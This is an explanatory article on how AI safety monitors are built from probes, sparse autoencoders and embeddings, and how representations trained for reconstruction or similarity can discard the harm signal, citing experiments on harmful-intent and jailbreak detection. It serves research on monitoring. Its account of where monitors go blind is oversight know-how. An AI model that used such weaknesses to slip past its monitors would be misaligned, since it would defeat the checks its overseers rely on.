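# Safety monitors built on representations trained for a different objective

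## How safety monitors are built in stages

A safety monitor checks an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal computations for signs of danger, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack or a model deceiving its user, and raises an alarm when it finds them. Companies run monitors because people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Google runs monitors on its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

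Many monitors work in stages. An early stage turns the text, or the model's internal state, into a more convenient form, and a later stage uses that form to answer the safety question. The early stage is often an existing component trained for something else, such as compressing a model's internal state or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The later stage receives only what the early stage passes on. If the early stage drops something that matters for safety, the monitor misses dangerous cases that a monitor with access to the original input could have caught.

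### One request, step by step

Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse as their test domain partly because harmful requests look so much like valuable defensive ones. For example, a hospital's IT staff or an extortionist might ask for a script that finds unpatched machines on the hospital's network.

The model first cuts the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, for each token at each of its layers. These vectors are the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, introduces them as the long lists of numbers between the words a model reads and the words it produces. The main vector is the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer while each layer adds its own contribution. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the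 Inside*,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention has added its output. Attention (Attn) mostly moves information between tokens, and the MLP mostly transforms the information at each token. Monitors often read the stream near the middle of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, read it at layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

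Next, an encoder turns the activations into an intermediate representation. One such encoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Each unit of its code is called a latent. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs that, for some models, expand about 4,096 numbers into 16,384 latents, of which about 100 are active on a typical input. Latents often match recognisable topics. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for security vulnerabilities in code. Researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and write a short label for it.

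A classifier then scores the representation. The classifier is usually a probe, a small and often linear model. A linear probe multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The underlying model produces one vector per token, but the monitor must give one verdict per request, so developers also have to choose how to combine tokens. They take the average, the maximum or just the last token. The choice can matter a good deal, because averaging may hide a harmful sentence in the middle of a long document.

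The last stage compares the score with a threshold. If the score exceeds it, the system blocks the request, alerts a person or runs a check that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. They trust the probe when its score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between to a full language model.

### The two loss functions

A loss is the number that training tries to make small, so it determines what a network learns to keep. In its usual form, the SAE's loss is

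$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\right]$$

where $x$ is an activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of latent $i$, which is never negative. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each $f_i$ by the length of that latent's direction in the dictionary. Without some such fix, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and stretching every direction to compensate, and the code would be no sparser than before. Other SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few latents for each token. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, kept 64 out of roughly half a million.

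The probe's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+\exp\left[-y_i\,(w^\top z_i+b)\right]\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the code for request $i$, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset, and $y_i$ is the safety label: $+1$ for harmful, $-1$ for benign. Suppose the probe gives the hospital request a raw score of 3. If the label is "harmful", the request adds about 0.05 to the sum. If the label is "benign", it adds about 3.05.

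Only the second formula contains $y$, so changing the safety labels would not change the SAE's loss. Developers normally freeze the encoder while training the probe, so a missed attack changes $w$ and $b$ but not the dictionary. Updating the dictionary too would require end-to-end training, in which the probe's errors also adjust the encoder.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a pipeline with all these parts. It runs 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts through an SAE and uses safety labels only after the SAE has produced its code. It then fits a probe with the logistic loss above plus a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and sets the threshold so that at most 5% of benign prompts raise an alarm.

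SAE developers track reconstruction as explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE recovers. A value of 0 means the SAE does no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means a perfect copy. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents, and each explained at least 65% of the variance. They called the training loss "only a proxy for what we actually care about", which was finding features that people can interpret and that explain the model's behaviour. Detecting harmful requests is a separate goal from finding such features.

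### What each representation was trained for

SAE codes are one of several representations a monitor can use. In the simplest arrangement, the probe reads the language model's activations directly, without a separate encoder. The upstream objective is then what the language model was trained to do, mainly to predict the next token and later to behave as a useful assistant. The activations are called "frozen" because training the probe doesn't change the model.

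A text embedding comes from a separate language model rather than the monitored one. This model is usually much smaller, and it reads the request and pools its token vectors into one vector for the whole text. According to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), developers generally train such models with contrastive learning: they take a text, a related text and some unrelated ones, and adjust the model until the related pair lies closer together than the unrelated texts. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) feed a 384-number embedding into a light classifier that outputs a probability of harm, and by default they block any request that scores 0.25 or above.

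Chen and colleagues use no unsafe examples. They train an SAE on activations from safe inputs and cluster the resulting codes. In the simpler of their two methods, a new request's score is the distance between its code and the nearest cluster centre, measured on the latents that safe inputs activate most often. The monitor therefore treats a request as unsafe when it is unlike the safe examples.

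Finally, a representation can be ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The loss is again squared reconstruction error, but an English description replaces the SAE's code. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to accept activations as input and answer questions about them, such as what secret word another model is hiding. The standard training mix, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), combines questions and answers about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the tokens before or after a given stretch of activations.

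| Representation | What its training rewarded | What a monitor uses it for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE codes | Rebuilding activations from a few latents | Spotting harassment, violence or false answers | Tillman and Mossing |
| Text embeddings | Placing related texts close together | Blocking harmful prompts and jailbreaks | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Models of normal data | Fitting safe inputs closely | Flagging unsafe inputs as atypical | Chen and colleagues |
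| Frozen activations | Predicting the next token, then acting as an assistant | Detecting requests for help with cyberattacks | Kramár and colleagues |
| Text descriptions of activations | Rebuilding activations from text, or answering questions about them | Auditing a model for hidden aims or unspoken beliefs | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |

### Why developers reuse general representations

Labelled data is scarce. Tillman and Mossing first trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens of unlabelled text, but their moderation data consisted of only 2,610 passages, labelled by hand by experts. That is too few to train a dictionary of half a million latents from scratch, but enough to train a probe with a thousand inputs. Labels also go out of date. Chen and colleagues point out that new attacks and categories of harm keep appearing, and that a classifier fitted to earlier attacks may generalise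 poorly to them.

The same general encoder can also work for many tasks. Tillman and Mossing used one SAE to detect harassment, violence and false answers, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They did not tune the SAE on any of these tasks and needed only a new probe for each.

Probes also add almost no computation, because the monitored model already computes the activations they read in order to reply. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use over 10,000 times less compute than language-model monitors, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate a saving of around a millionfold. Monitors built on embeddings offer speed and privacy. Ahmed and colleagues report that theirs takes 37.6 milliseconds per request, against 255 for Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, and the prompts never leave the operator's own machines. Monitors that read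 SAE codes save less compute than probes because the encoder has to run too. Monitors that read text descriptions save none, since a language model at least as large as the monitored one may have to write a paragraph about every activation.

Another advantage of sparse codes is that people can inspect them. If a probe relies on eight latents, a developer can read their labels and discard any latents that look irrelevant. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) call this readable input an intrinsic advantage of SAE probes, though they are otherwise sceptical of such probes.

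These are good reasons to reuse an encoder, but none shows that the encoder kept the information the monitor needs. Some no longer apply once a developer knows which harm to look for and has labelled examples of it. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs mainly for finding out what a model represents, and consider supervised methods such as linear probes the more direct tool for a behaviour researchers have already identified.

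### How to measure the cost

The usual summary of a detector is its AUROC. Pick one harmful and one benign case at random: the AUROC is the chance that the detector gives the harmful one the higher score. In symbols, following Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

where $S^+$ is the score of a harmful case and $S^-$ the score of a benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

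A working monitor needs a threshold, but AUROC is calculated without choosing one. If a service receives a million requests a day, a thousand of them harmful, and 1% of the benign requests set off the alarm, there will be nearly 10,000 false alarms a day. So operators care mostly about how the detector performs when false alarms are rare. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures this. The tester sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of benign cases exceed it, then counts the share of harmful cases that do. A monitor can have a high AUROC but mediocre recall. One in Gao's tests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Gao calculates that an operator who wants 95% confidence that false alarms will stay within 5% needs at least 59 independent benign cases to set a threshold.

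Researchers also test detectors out of distribution, on data that differ in kind from the training data. A detector may do well on new examples of the kind it trained on but fail on anything else, and attackers have good reason to supply other kinds. McKenzie and colleagues trained their detectors on conversations that GPT-4o generated, then tested them on medical notes, mental-health conversations and other outside collections. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on short prompts and included very long ones in the test.

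Researchers can use these measures to quantify how much a mismatched objective hurts a detector, by comparing its results with those of a detector trained on the richer input, using the same cases for both. Kantamneni and colleagues do this for SAEs. They train one probe on an SAE's latents and another on the raw activations behind those latents, using the same labelled prompts, and compare the two on the same held-out examples. For an embedding or a set of frozen activations, the richer input is the text itself, and the comparison is with a language model fine-tuned to classify that text. For a text description, the richer input is the activations. A monitor that learns only from normal data lacks labels instead, so Chen and colleagues compare theirs with an ordinary supervised probe.

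The measured gap between a richer input and a poorer one can be negative, meaning that a probe performs better on the poorer input. Each stage computes its output from the previous stage's output alone, so it cannot add information about the request, and the best possible rule for the richer input is at least as good as the best possible rule for the poorer one. In practice, though, probes are fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and a cruder code that represents the relevant facts plainly can be easier to learn from than the full activations.

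## How a representation can lose the safety signal

Suppose a model's activation for each request is just two numbers. The topic coordinate $t$ reflects what the request is about, and has mean 0 and variance 100. The harm coordinate $h$ is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for benign ones. Half the requests are harmful, so $h$ has variance 1. The two coordinates are independent, so knowing a request's topic doesn't help predict whether it is harmful.

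A developer now trains an encoder that may pass on only one number, and a decoder that rebuilds both coordinates from it. Both are linear, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The best solution is principal component analysis, which keeps the direction along which the data vary most. Along a direction at angle $\theta$ to the topic axis, the variance is

$$100\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta$$

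This is largest at $\theta = 0$, so the best code is the topic coordinate alone.

| Code | Mean squared error | Explained variance | AUROC for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic coordinate | 1 | 100/101, or 99% | 0.5 |
| Harm coordinate | 100 | 1/101, or 1% | 1.0 |

A probe trained on the topic code can do no better than chance, no matter how many labels it has, although one trained on the original pair of numbers makes no mistakes.

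Including a little of the harm coordinate in the code hardly helps. If the topic coordinate follows a bell curve, a code that adds the two coordinates has an AUROC of about 0.56, because variation in topic hides most of the difference in harm. Changing the scale of the harm coordinate has a much larger effect. If the developer multiplied $h$ by 11 before training the encoder, its variance would be 121 and the best code would keep harm and drop the topic, even though the harm coordinate would carry the same information as before.

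Real SAEs have thousands of latents, so they keep far more than one direction. The example proves only that a monitor can be useless even when its representation explains 99% of the variance. Whether real activations resemble the example has to be measured.

### Variance and importance in real networks

A feature can be important to a network's output and still account for little of the variance in its representations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It computed both correctly on every held-out example, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one only about 5%. Features that the network learned earlier, or that were more common in its data, also explained more of the variance.

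Something similar holds for harm in language models. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, studied 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The direction that best summarised the variance of benign prompts separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.665, and it caught under 5% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 benign examples reached an AUROC of 0.975 to 0.982, depending on the fitting method. On average, the harm direction (the difference between the two class means) lay 82° from the main direction of benign variance. A one-number code chosen for variance would therefore lose most of the harm signal in these models. Such a large angle is not unusual, since two random directions in a thousand dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

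Earlier work in computer vision found that reconstruction and classification can conflict. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) filtered a set of small photographs before training a network to classify them. The network reached 45% accuracy when they kept only the leading directions, which explained 90% of the variation in the pixels, and 55% when they kept only the trailing directions, which explained 20%. They also showed that a linear code of $K$ numbers serves both tasks equally well only if the $K$ strongest patterns of variation across the images are also the $K$ strongest patterns across their labels. Images without backgrounds came close to meeting this condition, even with codes a fifth the size of the input, but realistic photographs did not.

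Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) later narrowed this conclusion in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, which Balestriero co-wrote. They compared reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered copies of the same input. In their linear theory, reconstruction works better when the irrelevant features are small, and joint embedding works better when they are large. They also found that more unlabelled data alone doesn't make either method ignore irrelevant features, whereas a supervised model learns to ignore them given enough labelled data.

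*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) introduces Pixio, an encoder trained on 2 billion images to fill in the pixels of hidden blocks. Pixio matched or beat DINOv3, a leading encoder trained without pixel reconstruction, on most tests of depth estimation, 3D reconstruction and segmentation. On one set of indoor scenes, its depth error was 0.268, against 0.320 for DINOv3. These tasks depend on fine visual detail, which pixel reconstruction rewards. Reconstruction therefore suits questions where the information needed for the answer makes up a large part of the input, which may or may not be true of a safety question.

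### Rare concepts

Frequency matters as well as size. Suppose a concept appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens and, when it does, adds a vector of length $s$ to the activation, at right angles to everything else. If the SAE's dictionary has no latent for the concept, the reconstruction misses that whole vector each time. The average cost is

$$\text{added loss} = p\,s^2$$

Suppose a formatting concept appears on one token in 100 with length 2. Leaving it out adds 0.04 to an SAE's loss. A concept for nerve-agent synthesis might appear on one token in a million with length 10. Leaving it out adds 0.0001, which is 400 times less, although the concept is five times as strong when it appears. An SAE with room for one more latent would therefore lower its loss more by using it for formatting, which is the wrong choice for a monitor that looks for chemical weapons.

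Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, build a theory of SAE size on the same sum. They write the expected loss as

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. If every feature is simply present or absent, and all are the same size, the best dictionary of $N$ latents covers the $N$ most frequent features and nothing else. This fits what Templeton and colleagues observed in large SAEs, which learned concepts roughly in order of how often they occur.

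A bigger dictionary should then capture rarer concepts, but perhaps not in proportion to its size. Some features vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by using more and more latents to represent one such feature. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single common feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial features that also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss, so the problem may be mild in practice.

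The calculation assumes that each latent represents one feature. Feature absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs, violates this assumption. The calculation also assumes that a concept without its own latent is entirely lost, but a request about nerve agents would probably still activate latents for chemistry or poisons, and a probe could make some use of those.

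### The data-processing inequality

The rule that no stage of a monitor can add information about the request is known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. Let $y$ be the safety label, $x$ the activation and $z$ a code computed from $x$ alone. Then

$$I(x;y) \ge I(z;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the two-coordinate example, the activation carries one full bit about harm and the topic code carries none. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching statement about errors: the best possible classifier makes no more mistakes on $x$ than on $z$.

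The inequality allows a lossy code to keep everything relevant. For example, a code that kept only $h$ would discard 99% of the variance but no information about harm. The inequality also doesn't imply that a classifier trained on few labels will do worse on the code.

Turgeman and Tirer work out how much a code can help such a classifier. They take two classes of points scattered equally in every direction around two centres, and a classifier that estimates each centre from $N$ labelled examples and assigns new points to the nearer one. Their encoder reduces $d$ dimensions to $k$ without shrinking the distance between the true centres. The error is then lower on the code than on the original data for every finite $N$. With $d = 2{,}000$, $k = 1{,}000$ and moderately separated classes (centres three standard deviations apart), their formula gives these error rates:

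| Labelled examples per class | Original data | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The code helps because it removes dimensions that contain only noise, which corrupts the estimated centres when there are few labels. Developers can learn such an encoder from unlabelled data, but only because the direction between the classes has the greatest variance in this set-up. In the two-coordinate example, the direction between the classes has the least variance, so the same method would discard it.

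Some researchers define information relative to what a limited classifier can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which contain a lot of Shannon information about the enemy's plans that nobody can use before decrypting them. The paper therefore describes computation as creating usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect as making existing information easier to use, which does not violate the inequality. The papers differ only in terminology, since under both descriptions an encoder can help a simple probe, but the probe cannot recover information the encoder deleted.

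### Separating missing information from a poor classifier

When a monitor performs badly, then, the code may lack the information or the classifier may be failing to use it. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, give a way to tell these apart. They study a controller that reads some SAE latents and decides whether a language model should assist with a request, ask for clarification or decline. Each choice has a loss between 0 and 1 that reflects both safety and helpfulness, so refusing everything is not a free solution. They define four risks, or average losses:

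- $R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest risk possible with full information about the situation, the policy that applies and the evidence.
- $R_Z^\star$ is the lowest risk possible with the code, using any rule whatsoever.
- $R_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the lowest risk possible with the code and a restricted family of rules, such as linear ones.
- $R_{\hat\delta}$ is the risk of the rule that the developer actually fitted.

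Each risk is at least as large as the one before it, and the differences add up to the total excess:

$$R_{\hat\delta}-R_{\text{full}}=\underbrace{(R_Z^\star-R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{\mathcal{D}}-R_Z^\star)}_{\text{accessibility gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{\hat\delta}-R_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{fitting gap}}$$

A more flexible classifier can shrink the accessibility gap, and more labels or better optimisation can shrink the fitting gap, but shrinking the information gap requires a different input.

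One pair of requests from their data shows how an information gap arises. One person wants an acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral. Another wants fabricated supporting documents. The same policy governs both, and the controller reads two latents, each reduced to on or off. Both latents are off for both requests, so the controller receives identical inputs and has to treat the requests alike. Human raters' scores gave these losses:

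| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller assists with the meeting and declines the forgery, for a mean loss of (0 + 0.100)/2 = 0.050. With the shared code, its best option is to decline both, for a mean loss of 0.3125. The information gap is 0.2625, and no amount of training on that code would reduce it. Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

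Their audit of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 estimates the average effect. They trained two SAEs on the same layer, differing only in random initialisation and data order, and from each chose the two latents that individually reduced the loss most on a fitting set. They tested these on 96 synthetic situations from eight policy areas not used in the fitting. The model wrote a response for each of the three actions, and two people rated the responses for safety, adherence to policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. The lowest possible mean loss was 0.186 with full information. With the policy text and the two latents, it was 0.303 for one SAE and 0.295 for the other, so the information gaps were 0.117 and 0.108, with lower confidence bounds of 0.094 and 0.090. On another 80 situations, some from policy areas used in the fitting, both gaps were about 0.035.

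The gaps shrank as the controller received more latents, to 0.065 and 0.012 with eight latents and to zero for both with 32. The zeros are only weak evidence that 32 latents are enough, because 32 on-off values can give nearly every one of the 96 situations its own code. The best rule can then be a lookup table that would be useless on a new request.

The audit also supports weaker conclusions about SAE training than it may seem to. It compares the full situation with the final two bits, so it cannot show whether the information was lost in SmolLM2's activations, in the SAE, in the choice of two latents or in the rounding to on and off. Two bits can in principle signal one of three actions, so the problem is which two bits the controller received. The scores are also noisy because each combination of situation and action had only one rated response, and picking the lowest of several noisy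 losses can distort the gap. On the safety rating alone, the gaps were smaller, at 0.052 and 0.031.

Li and Shen measured all three gaps for another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a language model as the rater and no policy text in the controller's input. With 16 latents, the four risks were 0.338, 0.398, 0.444 and 0.466. Missing information therefore made up a little under half of the excess. Letting the rule use pairs of latents as well as single ones cut the accessibility gap from 0.047 to 0.007. A developer who saw only the final risk of 0.466 could not have known that a better rule could remove about a third of the excess.

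*Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) breaks risk down in a similar way, with separate terms for what the representation loses and what the learned rule fails to use. In its simulation, the learning term fell from about 0.025 with 20 training examples to zero by 200. The representation term came from random bit flips in the code, so more training examples could not reduce it.

### Comparing three detectors

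Li and Shen could calculate the best possible rule because their codes took only a few values. A full SAE code contains thousands of continuous numbers, so practically every request has a unique code, and an unrestricted rule could memorise the whole test set. Developers therefore need an approximate test, which they can get by comparing three detectors.

Three probes of the same kind, trained and tested on the same requests, can help measure what an SAE fails to preserve. Kantamneni and colleagues compare two of them, one on the raw activations $x$ and one on the SAE's code $z$. The third is on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A probe may do worse on the code than on the activations simply because it has 16,000 inputs to weigh instead of 4,000. The reconstruction has the same number of dimensions as the activations, so the difference between the probes' results on $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is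 a cleaner measure of what the SAE failed to preserve.

The difference between $\hat{x}$ and $z$ says more about fitting. The decoder is linear, $\hat{x} = Wz + b$, so a linear probe with weights $w$ on the reconstruction computes

$$w^\top \hat{x} = (W^\top w)^\top z + w^\top b$$

which is itself a linear probe on the code. The best linear probe on the code is therefore at least as good as the best one on the reconstruction. If the trained probes come out the other way round, the code did contain the signal and the training failed to find it. No such guarantee connects linear probes on $x$ and $z$, because the encoder is not linear. It may turn a pattern that a linear probe can't read into one that it can.

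| Raw activations | Code | Reconstruction | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | Poor | The SAE dropped or badly weakened the signal |
| Good | Poor | Good | The code has the signal, but the probe had too few labels or too strong a penalty on its weights |
| Good | Good | Poor | The decoder blends latents that the code keeps apart |
| Poor | Good | Either | The code makes the signal easier for a simple probe to learn |
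| Poor | Poor | Poor | The layer lacks the signal, or these probes cannot read it |

The two-coordinate example belongs in the top row, with AUROCs of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. If a monitor uses only a few latents, another detector trained on all of them is needed to separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of the selection. Repeating the comparison with more labels can help identify the cause of a gap, which should shrink if it comes from fitting and level off above zero if it comes from missing information. Trying a more flexible probe similarly tests whether the gap comes from the restriction to linear rules.

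A comparison of the three detectors should also include recall at a low false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer's two best methods for fitting a harm direction differed by only 0.007 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-positive rate one detected 80% of harmful prompts and the other 71%.

Shortcuts in the data can also distort the comparison. In Llorente-Saguer's datasets, nearly all the harmful prompts ended in a full stop and most of the benign ones did not, so a classifier that checked only the punctuation would have separated them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before fitting anything. Otherwise, a probe on raw activations might have scored well by detecting full stops, and an SAE that dropped the full stop would have appeared to lose information about harm.

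## Sparse autoencoder codes compared with raw activations

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into SAEs and wanted to find a practical task on which they beat simpler methods, so it tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that a linear probe on raw activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, while probes on SAE codes did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Most other comparisons also favour raw activations, usually by a smaller margin, though a few favour SAEs.

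### DeepMind's harmful-intent study

The team had expected SAE probes to generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. A probe on raw activations can use any direction, including ones that reflect incidental patterns in the training data, such as the formatting of the harmful examples. If each latent stands for one concept, a probe limited to a few latents should pick up fewer of these patterns.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that models should refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and kept the label "harmful" even when the jailbreak worked. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The resulting dataset had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

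The out-of-distribution set contained 3,850 examples from other collections, including one made up of harmless requests that sound toxic. It also used two published jailbreak prompts that were not in the training set, one of which gives the model a persona. The jailbreaks in the training set were role-play prompts and an adversarial suffix, a string of characters found by automated search.

All the probes used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training examples. Five or more latents closed most of the gap to the raw probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set and perform nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But the sparse probes lost more accuracy than the raw probe on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

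The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, which rules out a shortage of latents as the cause of any loss.

| Probe | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| AUROC lost by using the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| AUROC lost after fine-tuning the SAE on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

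A loss of 0.048 means many more ranking errors. The raw probe misranks at most one pair in 1,000, while the probe on the reconstruction misranks about one in 20. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of the loss.

The original SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection, and had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversation. Fine-tuning them on such conversations closed about half the gap for probes on latents and about a fifth of the gap for probes on reconstructions. New SAEs trained entirely on chat data did about as well as the fine-tuned ones. Adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, although the team warned that its measurements may have been noisy. All of these SAEs were still trained for reconstruction.

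Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the poor results of sparse probes and guess that several apply. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAE may have learned the right concepts, but not cleanly. Its dictionary may be missing some of the concepts needed. Or its latents may represent accidental patterns in the training data as well as they represent harm, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not make it more likely to learn to detect harm instead of those patterns.

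The reconstruction test narrows down these explanations. A probe on the reconstruction can combine every direction, so the complexity of harmful intent cannot explain why it performs worse. More likely, the SAE dropped or weakened directions that matter on unfamiliar prompts. As a result, the probe may also have relied more on patterns specific to HarmBench and Alpaca.

The baseline score was 0.999, so the study could show that SAEs perform worse but had almost no room to show a measurable improvement. A fairer test of what SAEs can add needs tasks on which probes trained on raw activations perform poorly.

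### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the DeepMind study, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These range from easy ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each prompt. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

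Trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test set will make SAEs look better than they are. The team avoided this with a procedure it calls the "quiver of arrows". For each task, it took five kinds of classifier for raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks, picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and measured that one on the test data. It then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should improve the test results.

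With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the second developer picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower test performance because validation scores are noisy, and a probe that scores highest on validation by luck will do worse on the test set.

Raw probes have an obvious advantage when clean data is plentiful, so the team also tried four harder conditions.

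| Condition | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | Positive cases made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on average |
| Covariate shift | Test prompts in another language, with altered names or in harder versions | SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression |

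The validation data would have misled both developers in the last two conditions, so the team compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression on raw activations. The covariate-shift test covered only eight datasets. In the scarce-data and imbalance tests, SAE probes scored higher in validation on some tasks, up to 40 in a given condition, but this produced no average gain.

The task of detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" shows how an SAE probe can fail after a shift. One latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. On this task and one other, removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. Irrelevant latents were therefore a smaller problem than relevant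 latents that responded only to familiar cases.

Few of the 113 tasks concern safety, and the team tested them all at one layer. Using a single layer may hurt SAE probes more than probes on raw activations. If that layer represents a concept only through many weak signals, a probe on raw activations can combine them all, while a probe on 16 latents misses most of them.

### Pooling over tokens

The best-known result in favour of SAEs comes from Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

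Their SAE classifiers did best with max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value across the prompt. On synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded as base64, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. The difference was smaller on the untranslated prompts. On the dataset labelled "human", the raw-activation classifier did slightly better. That result may matter more for a monitor that reads real users' messages, since the team trained both classifiers on synthetic data.

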